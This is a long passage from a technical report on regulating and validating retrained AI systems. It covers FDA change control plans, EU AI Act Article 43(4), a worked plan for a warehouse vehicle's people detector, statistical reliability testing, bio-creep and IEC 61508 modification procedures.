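Before authorising a plan for future changes, FDA must find that the device, including each listed modification, meets the ordinary standard for its route to market. Brown and Szewczyk, two lawyers at Ballard Spahr, explain in their summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), that the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable. For example, "improve accuracy" would be too vague, but FDA could assess retraining on scans from one named new scanner, with a stated minimum sensitivity. The device must also keep its intended use, though Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined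 Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that FDA allows some changes to the indications, meaning the conditions or patients for which doctors may use the device.

### What the modification protocol must cover

The protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. FDA distinguishes three kinds of data. The manufacturer builds the model from training data, compares candidate models using tuning data, and keeps test data out of training entirely. FDA avoids calling tuning "validation", so its use of the word is close to that of safety engineers. Test data should represent the intended patients and should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data. StarFish Medical, a device design company, adds that the protocol should explain how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, check it for bias and keep the test data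 separate.

The protocol identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining. For example, a manufacturer might retrain every quarter or after collecting a set number of new cases. The protocol must also justify any change to the model's architecture or parameters.

The evaluation part specifies the study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks. According to Ballard Spahr's summary, the manufacturer must also check that a change does not worsen specifications it was not meant to affect. For example, a team trying to reduce the warehouse vehicle's false stops would have to show that the new detector did not miss more people.

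In the update procedure, the manufacturer explains how a new version will reach users, what it will tell them, how it will monitor real-world performance and when it will restore the previous version. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) also includes user training. FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan, and update the labelling with current performance and a description of the changes made. A hospital can then find out whether its software has changed since the hospital tested it.

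### Automatic and site-specific changes

FDA's guidance covers manual changes, in which a person takes part in the work or the decision, and automatic changes, which FDA calls "continuous learning". According to Ropes & Gray, a plan for automatic updates needs limits on how far they may go.

FDA's phrase also covers software that retrains a model, tests a fixed copy against the acceptance criteria and installs it without human approval. When a model learns in service, each change takes effect before it can be tested against those criteria. FDA does not exclude devices that learn this way, but it is hard to see how such a device could follow an ordinary modification protocol.

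Brown and Szewczyk also distinguish global changes, which apply to every device, from local ones, which differ between sites. FDA's preference for test data from other sites suits a model that every hospital shares. A model tuned to one hospital also needs test cases from that hospital that were not used to tune it, because good results elsewhere may hide errors caused by local equipment or patients. A manufacturer with fifty local models would need fifty such test sets, and a small clinic may have too few patients to supply one.

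### Changes that need a new submission

A manufacturer with an authorised plan has to decide which of three situations it is in.

1. If the description includes the change and the manufacturer followed the protocol, it may release the new version. It records the change and its analysis in its quality system, without asking FDA again.
2. If the description does not include the change, FDA's ordinary rules apply. A significant change will probably need a new submission, while a minor one may not.
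3. If the description includes the change but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission before release. Missing a performance criterion can put it in this position.

A manufacturer does not have to make a planned change, so it can discard a retrained model that fails its tests and keep selling the old version without breaching the plan. Releasing the failed model under the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could seek seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer also cannot relax the pass mark on its own, because changing the plan requires FDA's authorisation.

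### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024, found plans in 28, or 16.7%. Radiology accounted for 15 of them, neurology for 4 and anaesthesiology for 3. The low share suggests that advance approval was still unusual, at least in that year. Manufacturers of the other 140 devices can still retrain them, making a new submission for each significant change.

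MedDeviceGuide, a trade website and not a strong source, describes retraining as the most common change authorised in plans for imaging devices. It also cites a 2026 scoping review of radiology devices, which found that most public summaries for devices with plans did not mention continuous monitoring or retraining triggered by drift. The full plans may include these, because FDA allows manufacturers to leave trade secrets out of public summaries. But hospitals that rely on those summaries cannot tell what would prompt an update.

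One documented case is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised its plan for future changes together with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, the manufacturer also had to show non-inferiority in patient subgroups, meaning that the new version was not worse than the previous one by more than a set margin.

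Fibresolve is a locked device, so its update is an example of offline retraining. Neither that case nor the 2024 count of 28 plans shows that FDA has authorised a plan for in-service learning.

### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's provision, Article 43(4), is much shorter. It requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, but exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, reads this exemption as covering online learning from user interactions, provided that the changes stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Periodic retraining may not need the exemption, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification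 already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

The provision depends on high-risk duties that do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the 2026 Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices. It did not amend Article 43(4).

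High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether an ordinary retrained version counts as a significant design change, so a supplier who releases a retrained version every month should not rely on the exemption lasting long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

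The Omnibus also moved machinery, including the warehouse vehicle, to a part of the Act where Article 43 does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lists the AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect, and Article 43 is not among them. The supplier will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification, which CERRE describes as similar to the established test in EU product law.

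### How precise the EU description must be

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. In an example from CERRE, an employer retrains a recruitment model on the latest twelve months of applications. The model's accuracy for different demographic groups may then change. A provider could describe the planned change as "periodic retraining on recent applications", or it could set a maximum change in accuracy for each group. The second description gives an assessor far more to check, but nothing in Article 43(4) clearly requires it.

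The Commission may eventually settle the matter in guidelines on substantial modification, which Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires it to issue. However, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk. In June, CERRE was still recommending what the later guidance should contain. Harmonised standards might also have supplied the detail, but they were delayed, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the duties.

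In the meantime, *Governing medical AI* treats FDA's plan as the most developed reference point. It also mentions joint principles from 2023, in which the US, Canadian and British regulators ask for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. An EU provider could sensibly use the three parts of FDA's plan, although this would not guarantee acceptance in Europe.

FDA examines every plan it authorises, but under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems other than biometric ones assess their own conformity. This makes the missing detail more serious, because the company that benefits from a broad description may also be the only one to review it before release.

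European medical devices face a further difficulty, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own rules on significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell fixed models. The reform would add predetermined change control plans to that regulation too.

### A plan for the warehouse detector

The supplier of the warehouse vehicle can agree a plan with its assessor, even though no regulator offers it an FDA-style authorisation. Suppose the supplier has 200 vehicles of design B, with the independent laser scanner, in fifty customers' buildings. A short plan might read as follows.

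1. Permitted change. The supplier may retrain the detector once a month on new images from forty listed buildings, taken with the current camera at its current height. The network's architecture stays the same, and every vehicle receives the same version.
2. Exclusions. The plan does not cover a new camera, outdoor use, a building outside the original fifty, a higher vehicle speed or any change to the scanner or brakes.
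3. Data. The other ten buildings supply test images only. A second person checks the labels of all test images.
4. Acceptance. Each version must recognise a person at 2.5 metres within 0.3 seconds in at least 998 of 1,000 staged approaches. For people who stand, kneel or are partly hidden, it must stay within a fixed margin of both the previous version and the first approved version.
5. Release. The supplier keeps the previous version ready to restore and tells customers what has changed.
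6. Impact. The main risk is that a new version misses more people and so depends more on the scanner. The supplier counts every scanner stop for a person and reviews the footage.
7. Stopping rule. If the fleet has more than 20 such stops in a month, the supplier restores the previous version. It makes no further release under the plan until an impact analysis has explained the cause. Two failed candidates in a row also suspend the plan.

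Clause 3 follows FDA's preference for testing at sites that did not supply training data. The exclusions cover changes that would make the test images a poor guide to performance in use. A new camera may produce different colours and distortion. Outdoor use adds low sun and rain, which can affect the scanner as well as the camera.

The stopping rule can catch a rise in misses from 0.5 to 5 per vehicle a year, which the acceptance test is too small to detect. At 0.5 misses per vehicle, the fleet should have about 8 scanner stops for people each month. If the stops are independent, chance alone would push the count above the limit of 20 in only about one month in 6,000. At 5 misses per vehicle, the fleet would have about 83 stops a month and would pass the limit in roughly eight days. But a version that doubled the number of stops would pass it in only about one month in six, so the supplier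 would also need to watch the trend. Design A has no scanner stops to count, so its supplier might learn of the same deterioration only from collisions and near misses.

Each release still needs an authorised modification request under IEC 61508. With the plan in place, the supplier can prepare most of that request once and add the new test results each month.

### Narrow plans and broad plans

The warehouse plan covers new work clothing and dimmer lamps in buildings where the vehicles already operate, but not a fifty-first customer. It also doesn't cover a new camera model, although the manufacturer is quite likely to discontinue the current one during the vehicles' working life. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* likewise objects that manufacturers of innovative medical devices often cannot predict, when they submit their plans, which changes will be useful.

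The supplier could write "any indoor warehouse" instead of listing buildings. That wording would cover the fifty-first customer, but also a cold store full of mist or a building with mirrored walls. An assessor who approved it would be accepting conditions that nobody had examined.

The FDA's approach is to limit the changes and set the tests in advance. Its reviewers assess the planned change, the method and the pass marks, and the manufacturer may release a version only if it passes. This is reasonable where tests can measure a change's effect, as they largely can for new images of the same kind. It is weaker for a scope as broad as "any indoor warehouse", because ten test buildings may not include anything like a cold store.

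Small losses can also add up over successive updates. If each version may recognise up to half a percentage point fewer people than the one before, a detector that starts at 99% could fall to 93% after twelve releases, even though every release passed. The Fibresolve plan and clause 4 of the warehouse plan guard against this by holding each update to the original targets as well as comparing it with its predecessor. CERRE suggests that the EU consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add compliance costs.

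US law has a related safeguard for the 510(k) route. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with one that has a plan, section 515C requires it to use the version from before any changes under the plan. A later version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a new submission. Without this rule, a competitor could base its claim on a version whose test results FDA had never reviewed.

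Even a narrow plan can affect systems it doesn't cover. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates surgical risk, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the first system retrains it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their suppliers tested. The ward alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed them. To catch this, the first supplier's impact assessment would have to cover the systems that use the score, and their suppliers would need notice before the update.

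A narrow plan is still worth having for a fleet with monthly releases. New images from the same buildings would account for most releases, while a change of camera might come once in several years and can reasonably wait for a fresh assessment. The supplier could also assess each new building separately and add it to the plan once tests there had shown how the detector performs.

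## Validation: how far tests of one version support the next

The change plan specifies in advance the tests that each version of the warehouse detector must pass. The number of tests needed for the April version depends on whether results from the March version can count towards its validation.

### What a validation record covers

IEC's 1997 draft lists what a validation record must contain: a dated account of the work, the version of the safety requirements, the safety function being validated, the tools and their calibration data, the results, any discrepancies from the expected results, and the configuration of the item tested, along with the procedures and test environment. For a model retrained monthly, most of this can stay the same, but the configuration and the results cannot. On a strict reading, if the record names the March weights, the April version is unvalidated until the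 supplier repeats the validation stage.

Experience in service faces a similar restriction. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, explain that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if it involves an identical system under identical conditions of use. They suggest that this is too harsh, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically and the old results are still relevant, even though they are no longer a sample of the behaviour the assessor wants to predict. Their examples of changes include fixing known defects and adding a safety monitor. It is less clear that a monthly update counts as small, since retraining can alter every weight in a network.

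### The cost of starting afresh

Suppose the supplier ignores all earlier results and tests each version from the beginning. If the detector fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it handles n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the supplier needs enough tests to make that chance no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

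n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 independent tests with no failures. For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives a failure-free test time of −ln(1 − C) divided by the maximum acceptable rate, where C is the confidence level.

| Claim at 99% confidence | Failure-free testing per version | Total for 12 versions a year |
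|---|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 100 demands | 459 demands | about 5,500 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 4,603 demands | about 55,000 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 46,050 demands | about 553,000 demands |
| Below 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours | about 46 million hours | about 553 million hours |

A supplier could perhaps stage 55,000 approaches a year, but those tests would support a claim far too weak for design A, which has no backup for the detector. Under that claim, a vehicle that has to brake for people 10,000 times a year could still miss a person on ten of those occasions.

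The last row is closer to what design A needs, since its target is an hourly rate. A fleet of 200 vehicles running day and night accumulates about 146,000 hours a month, so it would need 26 years to test a single version. To finish within the month, the supplier would need about 63,000 vehicles. One month without a dangerous failure in the fleet of 200 supports a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

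These figures assume that the detector never fails during the test. A test designed from the start to allow one failure needs about 6,600 demands instead of 4,603. The acceptance test in the warehouse plan allows two misses in 1,000 approaches, so passing it shows, at 99% confidence, only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 person in 120. That miss rate can be enough for design B, which has a laser scanner.

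The problem long predates retraining. The standard references on it are Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Salako and colleagues cite both in explaining that showing very high reliability from good behaviour alone can take an infeasible number of failure-free runs or improbably strong prior evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at SIL 4, even though its own guidance acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Monthly retraining makes the problem worse because the count of failure-free runs restarts with each new version.

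The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that they represent the work the vehicle will do. Ten approaches by the same actor in the same jacket provide less evidence than ten approaches by different people. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers conservative bounds that do not require independence, but a supplier who uses them still has to choose realistic tests.

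### Borrowing confidence from the previous version

In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor starts with a probability for each possible level of reliability and updates these probabilities as test results arrive. The starting probabilities are called the prior, and evidence from March could enter the April assessment through them. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate of a neural network, and a convenient guess may make the result too optimistic.

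With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor does not have to guess a full prior. The assessor makes only a few statements about the prior that the evidence supports. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes, the calculation then updates every prior compatible with those statements in the ordinary way, and the assessor takes the worst result. The more the assessor can say about the prior, the closer this result comes to that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

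In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues extended the method to a system that replaces an older one. The extended method would apply to the warehouse detector as follows.

1. The assessor states what is known about the March version, for example 99% confidence that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000.
2. The assessor states a confidence, c, that the April version is no worse than the March version. Here c is 90%.
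3. The supplier tests the April version and sees no failures.
4. The calculation finds the highest probability of failure on the next demand that is compatible with all of this.

With these inputs, the worst-case probability is about 0.11 before any tests, because the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the April version fails every time. It falls to 0.005 after 10 failure-free tests, to 0.00104 after 1,000, and to about 0.001 after 10,000. It can never go below 0.001, because the assessor has not claimed that the March version is any better than 1 in 1,000 and so cannot assume that the April version is.

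The saving compared with 4,603 tests is smaller than it looks, because 0.00104 is an average over the assessor's beliefs, whereas the test-count formula gives 99% confidence in a limit. Under the same two statements, the assessor cannot be more than 89% confident that the April version fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, however many tests it passes. The other 11% of the assessor's belief could lie just above that limit, where the version is almost as likely to pass every test as it is just below the limit.

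An assessor who can describe the old system's reliability in more detail can support a stronger claim about the new one. Littlewood and colleagues also worked through cases in which the assessor has a full distribution for the old system's failure probability, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. The table shows the result after 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, and the number of tests the formula would require for the same figure at 99% confidence.

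| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst-case expected failure probability | Tests required by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ | about 40,000 |
| 99% | 3.92 × 10⁻⁵ | about 117,000 |
| 100% | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ | about 175,000 |

The comparison is rough because the middle row uses a slightly different distribution for the old system and all three rows compare an expected value with a confidence limit. Still, at 90% confidence the assessor would need more than twice as many tests as one who applied the formula and ignored the old system. The old system's record reduces the number of tests needed only when the assessor is almost certain that the new system is no worse.

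Two later papers also suggest that old evidence is worth less than its volume implies. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, after which more winter evidence makes little difference. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so there is no equivalent figure yet for a retrained model.

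Salako and colleagues found that old evidence can increase the number of new tests needed. In their reference case, 75.5 million failure-free runs of a single system support 95% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 100 million. When the old system had only a short record, every form of improvement claim they examined required more new runs than that. Most required fewer as the old record grew from about 10 million to 1 billion runs, but beyond that the requirement rose again without limit. The worst-case prior allowed for the possibility that an extremely good old system implies a replacement that just misses its target, which Salako and colleagues expect readers to find absurd. They advise rechecking the evidence to see whether it supports a further statement that would rule this possibility out.

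### When the belief in improvement is wrong

All these results depend on the assessor's choice of c. If c is too high, the result is no longer conservative, and the assessor cannot tell this from the calculation. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real assessment that had put a number on c. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious choice, since programmers intend to improve the software and succeed more often than not. A supplier of retrained models could also use its own history to choose c. If 3 of its last 30 versions turned out worse than their predecessors, there is little basis for a c above 90%, and even that assumes the supplier would have noticed every bad version.

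The reasoning about bug fixes applies only partly to retraining. Fixing a known fault usually leaves the rest of a program unchanged, but retraining can introduce new errors, such as failing to detect people who kneel. If the test approaches include few people who kneel, the April version will pass despite this error. Littlewood and colleagues prove that failure-free tests can only strengthen the belief that the new system is no worse, so in this case a poorly chosen test would make the assessor more confident in a false belief.

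The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a supposedly easier environment. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the platform.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the March version's reliability distribution as the prior for April is too optimistic once test results arrive, even if the assessor is certain that April is no worse. In the case from the table's last row, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ after 100,000 tests, a third of the worst-case figure. It allows the tests to raise the assessor's opinion of April above anything known about March, although "no worse" may mean only "equally good".

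### Errors that build up over a year of releases

An acceptance test that rarely passes an unsafe update may still pass one if many are submitted. Suppose an unsafe update has a 5% chance of passing, and the supplier submits twelve unsafe updates in a year. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

A version that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests without a failure. If the supplier tests twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 11%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the supplier would need about 7,100 failure-free tests per version, or 85,000 a year.

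Performance can also decline without any mistaken approval, because the small losses that a change plan permits can add up. Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each shown to be only slightly worse than the last, can end with one that hardly works.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies what happens when a fixed policy approves updates automatically. Under its definition, an update is acceptable if it is better than the reference model on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. One of its examples is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of blockages it found) and a specificity of 89% (the share of clear scans it correctly passed). With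 a margin of one point, an update that lowered sensitivity to 86% and raised specificity to 89.1% would be acceptable. After twelve updates that each lowered sensitivity by one point, the software would find only 75% of blockages.

A manufacturer might plausibly propose two of the policies in the study. "Baseline" compares every candidate with the original model. This limits the total loss, but a single update can undo nearly all of a manufacturer's earlier improvements, even large ones. "Reset" compares each candidate with the model now in use, which encourages improvement but lets small losses add up. Both policies apply the same error rate to every test, so mistaken approvals accumulate.

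Feng and colleagues proposed two alternative approval policies. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportions of bad approvals and bad benchmarks. Both apply a total error limit to the whole series of updates and compare candidates with earlier approved models as well as the current one. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such limits. The two alternatives controlled it without greatly reducing the number of good updates approved.

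The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier method's error guarantees fail if either changes, and develops approval policies for changing data. Warehouses change too, so a supplier could not rely on the 2019 guarantees as they stand. It could still keep the simpler safeguard in clause 4 of the warehouse plan, the comparison with the first approved version.

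### Reusing and refreshing a test set

The warehouse supplier can record 1,000 staged approaches once and replay the recordings to each new version of the detector. This is much cheaper than staging them again every month. It also makes the comparison between versions fair, because each version processes the same images.

With repeated use, however, the test set stops being independent of the models. Engineers who learn that the March version failed on recordings from one dim corridor will collect more training images like them. By December the detector may do well on those recordings but no better than before elsewhere, even if nobody has trained it on the test images.

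In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several FDA researchers, looked for ways to reuse one test set safely. Under their procedures, the developer learns only whether each version passed. This limits what the developer can learn, but each candidate can still depend on earlier results. The April candidate may depend on whether March passed, the May candidate on the March and April results, and so on. Over twelve updates, there are 2¹² − 1, or 4,095, candidates that the developer might conceivably submit.

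The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among all the candidate versions, most of which nobody will ever build. If the supplier accepts a 5% chance of approving any unsafe version, each test can have only about a 0.0012% chance of approving one. By a standard approximation, a test this strict needs roughly four times as many images as a test at the 5% level to keep an 80% chance of approving a good update.

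Feng and colleagues waste less of the 5% error allowance by passing it from one test to the next. The supplier decides in advance how to divide the allowance, and when a version passes, its share moves to later versions. A supplier who expects every update to pass could put the whole 5% on the first test and hand it on each month. The first failure would then leave nothing for later versions, so a more cautious supplier would keep some in reserve. Feng and colleagues also developed procedures that account for the similarity between successive models, since versions trained on mostly the same data tend to make the same errors. In their experiments, the new procedures kept the rate of unsafe approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

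Reporting only a pass or fail is hard to reconcile with IEC's 1997 draft safety standard, which requires the validation team to document its analysis when actual results differ from expected ones. Someone therefore has to examine the cases where the detector missed a person. If the training engineers read that analysis, they learn far more about the test set than they would from a pass or fail. The supplier could assign the analysis to an assessor who does not advise the training team, or remove each recording from the test set once the engineers have seen it.

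A fixed test set also becomes dated, even if the supplier protects it carefully. The 2022 procedures assume that the test cases come from the population in which the model will work. Recordings made before the warehouse introduced new work clothing no longer meet that condition. Fresh images solve both problems, and the 2019 bio-creep study used newly collected data for all its tests. However, fresh images do not reduce the 46% chance of a mistaken approval, which depends on the number of tests and their error rates.

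New recordings also make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose the March version found 99.5% of people in the old recordings, and the April version finds 99.0% in the new ones. The April version may be worse, or the new recordings may be harder. The supplier can tell which by running the March version on the new recordings. If the March version finds only 98.8%, the April version is probably an improvement. A reasonable compromise is to replace the oldest 200 of the 1,000 recordings each month and test the outgoing and incoming versions on the same set. Every recording would then be less than six months old, and most of the set would still allow comparison with earlier months.

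### Reweighting results when conditions change

Sometimes the detector stays the same but the mix of situations around it changes. If the supplier has measured the miss rate separately in each situation, it can recalculate the overall rate without new tests:

overall miss rate = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ,

where each w is the share of encounters in one situation and each q is the miss rate there. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people in good light and 1% in dim light. If 10% of encounters are in dim light, the overall rate is 0.19%. In winter, when the share rises to 40%, it becomes 0.46%. A single test result from the summer would have hidden this.

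The method needs enough tests in every situation, and a large total can include situations with very few. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a framework that keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. Each record holds an estimated success rate and its uncertainty, which shrinks as cases accumulate. The framework also estimates how often each situation occurs, and combines the two sets of estimates into an overall figure. If the system assigns only an 80% probability to rain, 80% of the result counts towards the rain record and 20% towards the dry one.

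Herd and colleagues tested the framework on a YOLOv12 object detector and street images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people marked in the images.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
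| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled rate of 0.653 appears very certain, but the detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate records, they got the same overall rate with about 21 times the uncertainty, because their combined figure accounts for how little is known about the rare situations. They use the foggy case to argue for more testing or a restriction on use. Unless the 22 people came from only a handful of images, the small sample supports the stronger conclusion that the detector is probably worse in fog, because a detector with a true rate of 0.65 would almost never find so few.

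With very few cases, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The framework estimates the detection rate at one in three instead of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67. That is a sensible way to express ignorance, but an assessor should not treat it as evidence that the detector finds a third of such trucks.

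Combining conditions quickly produces many rare situations. Four levels of light, five postures, four degrees of concealment and five types of floor give 400 combinations. The 1,000 approaches in the warehouse plan would supply two or three tests for each combination, while 4,603 tests for each would require about 1.8 million in total. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations in a hierarchy to reduce the number of tests. This works only if the detector behaves similarly within each group, and the supplier would have to check that again after retraining.

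The framework also assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and gives old and new observations equal weight, which is a serious limitation for a model that changes every month. When the supplier releases a new detector, it can keep its estimate of how often people kneel in dim light, because that depends on the warehouse. But its estimate of how often the detector misses them applies only to the version tested. If the supplier kept adding results to the same records, a year of good results from earlier versions could hide a poor start by the current one. The supplier should therefore start new detection records with each release and separately justify any credit it claims for earlier versions.

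## Modification: when retraining requires earlier stages to be repeated

Every monthly release of the people detector needs its own tests, but testing may not be enough. If a release introduces a hazard that nobody has analysed, or no longer fits an assumption behind the safety requirements, the supplier first has to redo the hazard analysis or the requirements. IEC 61508 has a procedure for deciding which earlier stage to return to.

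The procedure applies to retraining even when releases are routine. In a note in the draft of the standard's software part, IEC (1997) states that software, unlike hardware, cannot be maintained and "is always modified".

### The modification procedure

IEC's 1997 draft of the general part sets out six steps.

1. Request. An authorised request describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Typical reasons are a systematic fault, a new law or operating records that show performance below target.
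2. Impact analysis. Engineers assess what the change could do to every safety-related system. They include enough hazard and risk analysis to decide which stages to repeat, and how thoroughly.
3. Authorisation. The decision to go ahead depends on the results of the impact analysis.
4. Return. If the change affects functional safety, the work goes back to the appropriate earlier stage.
5. Repetition. The team carries out every later stage again, under the ordinary requirements for that stage.
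6. Record. A dated log refers to the request, the impact analysis, the repeated tests and all the documents that the change affects.

Permission is therefore needed twice, once to open the modification and once to carry it out. The impact analysis must cover safety both during and after the modification, and must allow for other changes under way at the same time. For example, a customer might move its racks in the same week as a release and create blind corners that the supplier's tests did not include. IEC also warns against assuming that test procedures from the first commissioning will still be practical. Staged approaches are much harder to arrange in an aisle where people are working than in an empty building.

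A guide to the 2010 edition, published by the functional safety assessment scheme CASS (2023), adds that the plan should cover every copy of the software in service, including those at different sites. For a fleet of 200 vehicles in 50 buildings, the supplier has to know which version each vehicle is running.

In-service learning leaves no time for these steps between changes, so the supplier could apply the procedure only to the learning rule and its limits.

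### Why impact analysis is hard for a neural network

Under CASS, an impact analysis should identify which parts of the software will change and which other parts the change will affect. In a conventional program, an engineer can often keep both sets of parts small. For example, if a correction concerns only the module that records battery charge, and the braking module uses none of that module's data, the engineer need not repeat most of the braking tests.

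Retraining can alter every weight in the detector, and most weights influence the response to many images. An engineer comparing the March and April weight files would find millions of differences but could not tell from them whether the vehicle still recognises someone carrying a box.

There is a precedent in ordinary software. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and changing its optimisation setting can rearrange those instructions throughout the program without any edit to the source. Under CASS, assessors should treat any change in that setting as a significant modification. Retraining is similar because the training code may stay the same while everything it produces changes.

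The order of the steps is also a problem, because a manager must consider a change's expected impact before authorising it, but nobody can measure the retrained network's behaviour before it exists. The supplier can solve this by splitting the analysis. Before training, engineers review the new data, the hazards and the limits on what may change, and a manager authorises the training run. After training, they compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's, and the manager decides whether to release it. Under a change plan, most of the pre-training analysis is already done.

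### What to re-verify at each SIL

The table shows what IEC's 1997 draft recommends after a software modification. A supplier who omits a "highly recommended" measure should explain why and get the assessor's agreement.

| Work after a modification | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
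| Re-verify the changed module | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Re-verify affected modules | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Revalidate the complete system | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Configuration management and the recording and analysis of data are highly recommended at all four levels.

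For a retrained detector, the changed module is the entire network, so the supplier re-verifies all of it even at SIL 1. The affected modules are the ones that use its output. Suppose the braking software ignores any detection with a confidence score below 0.6. If the April version finds the same people as the March version but gives them lower scores, the vehicle may keep driving towards people it used to stop for, and tests of the network alone could miss this.

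In design A, where the detector is the only protection, the supplier would have some freedom to omit complete revalidation if the braking function were SIL 2. That freedom makes sense when engineers can show that most of a program is unaffected by a change. A supplier that retrains a network can rarely show this, so it should revalidate the complete function whatever the SIL. CASS's guide similarly calls for a process at every SIL that includes revalidation of the complete system and regression testing (rerunning old tests to find anything that has got worse), although the scope of the work still depends on the SIL.

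### New errors behind a better average

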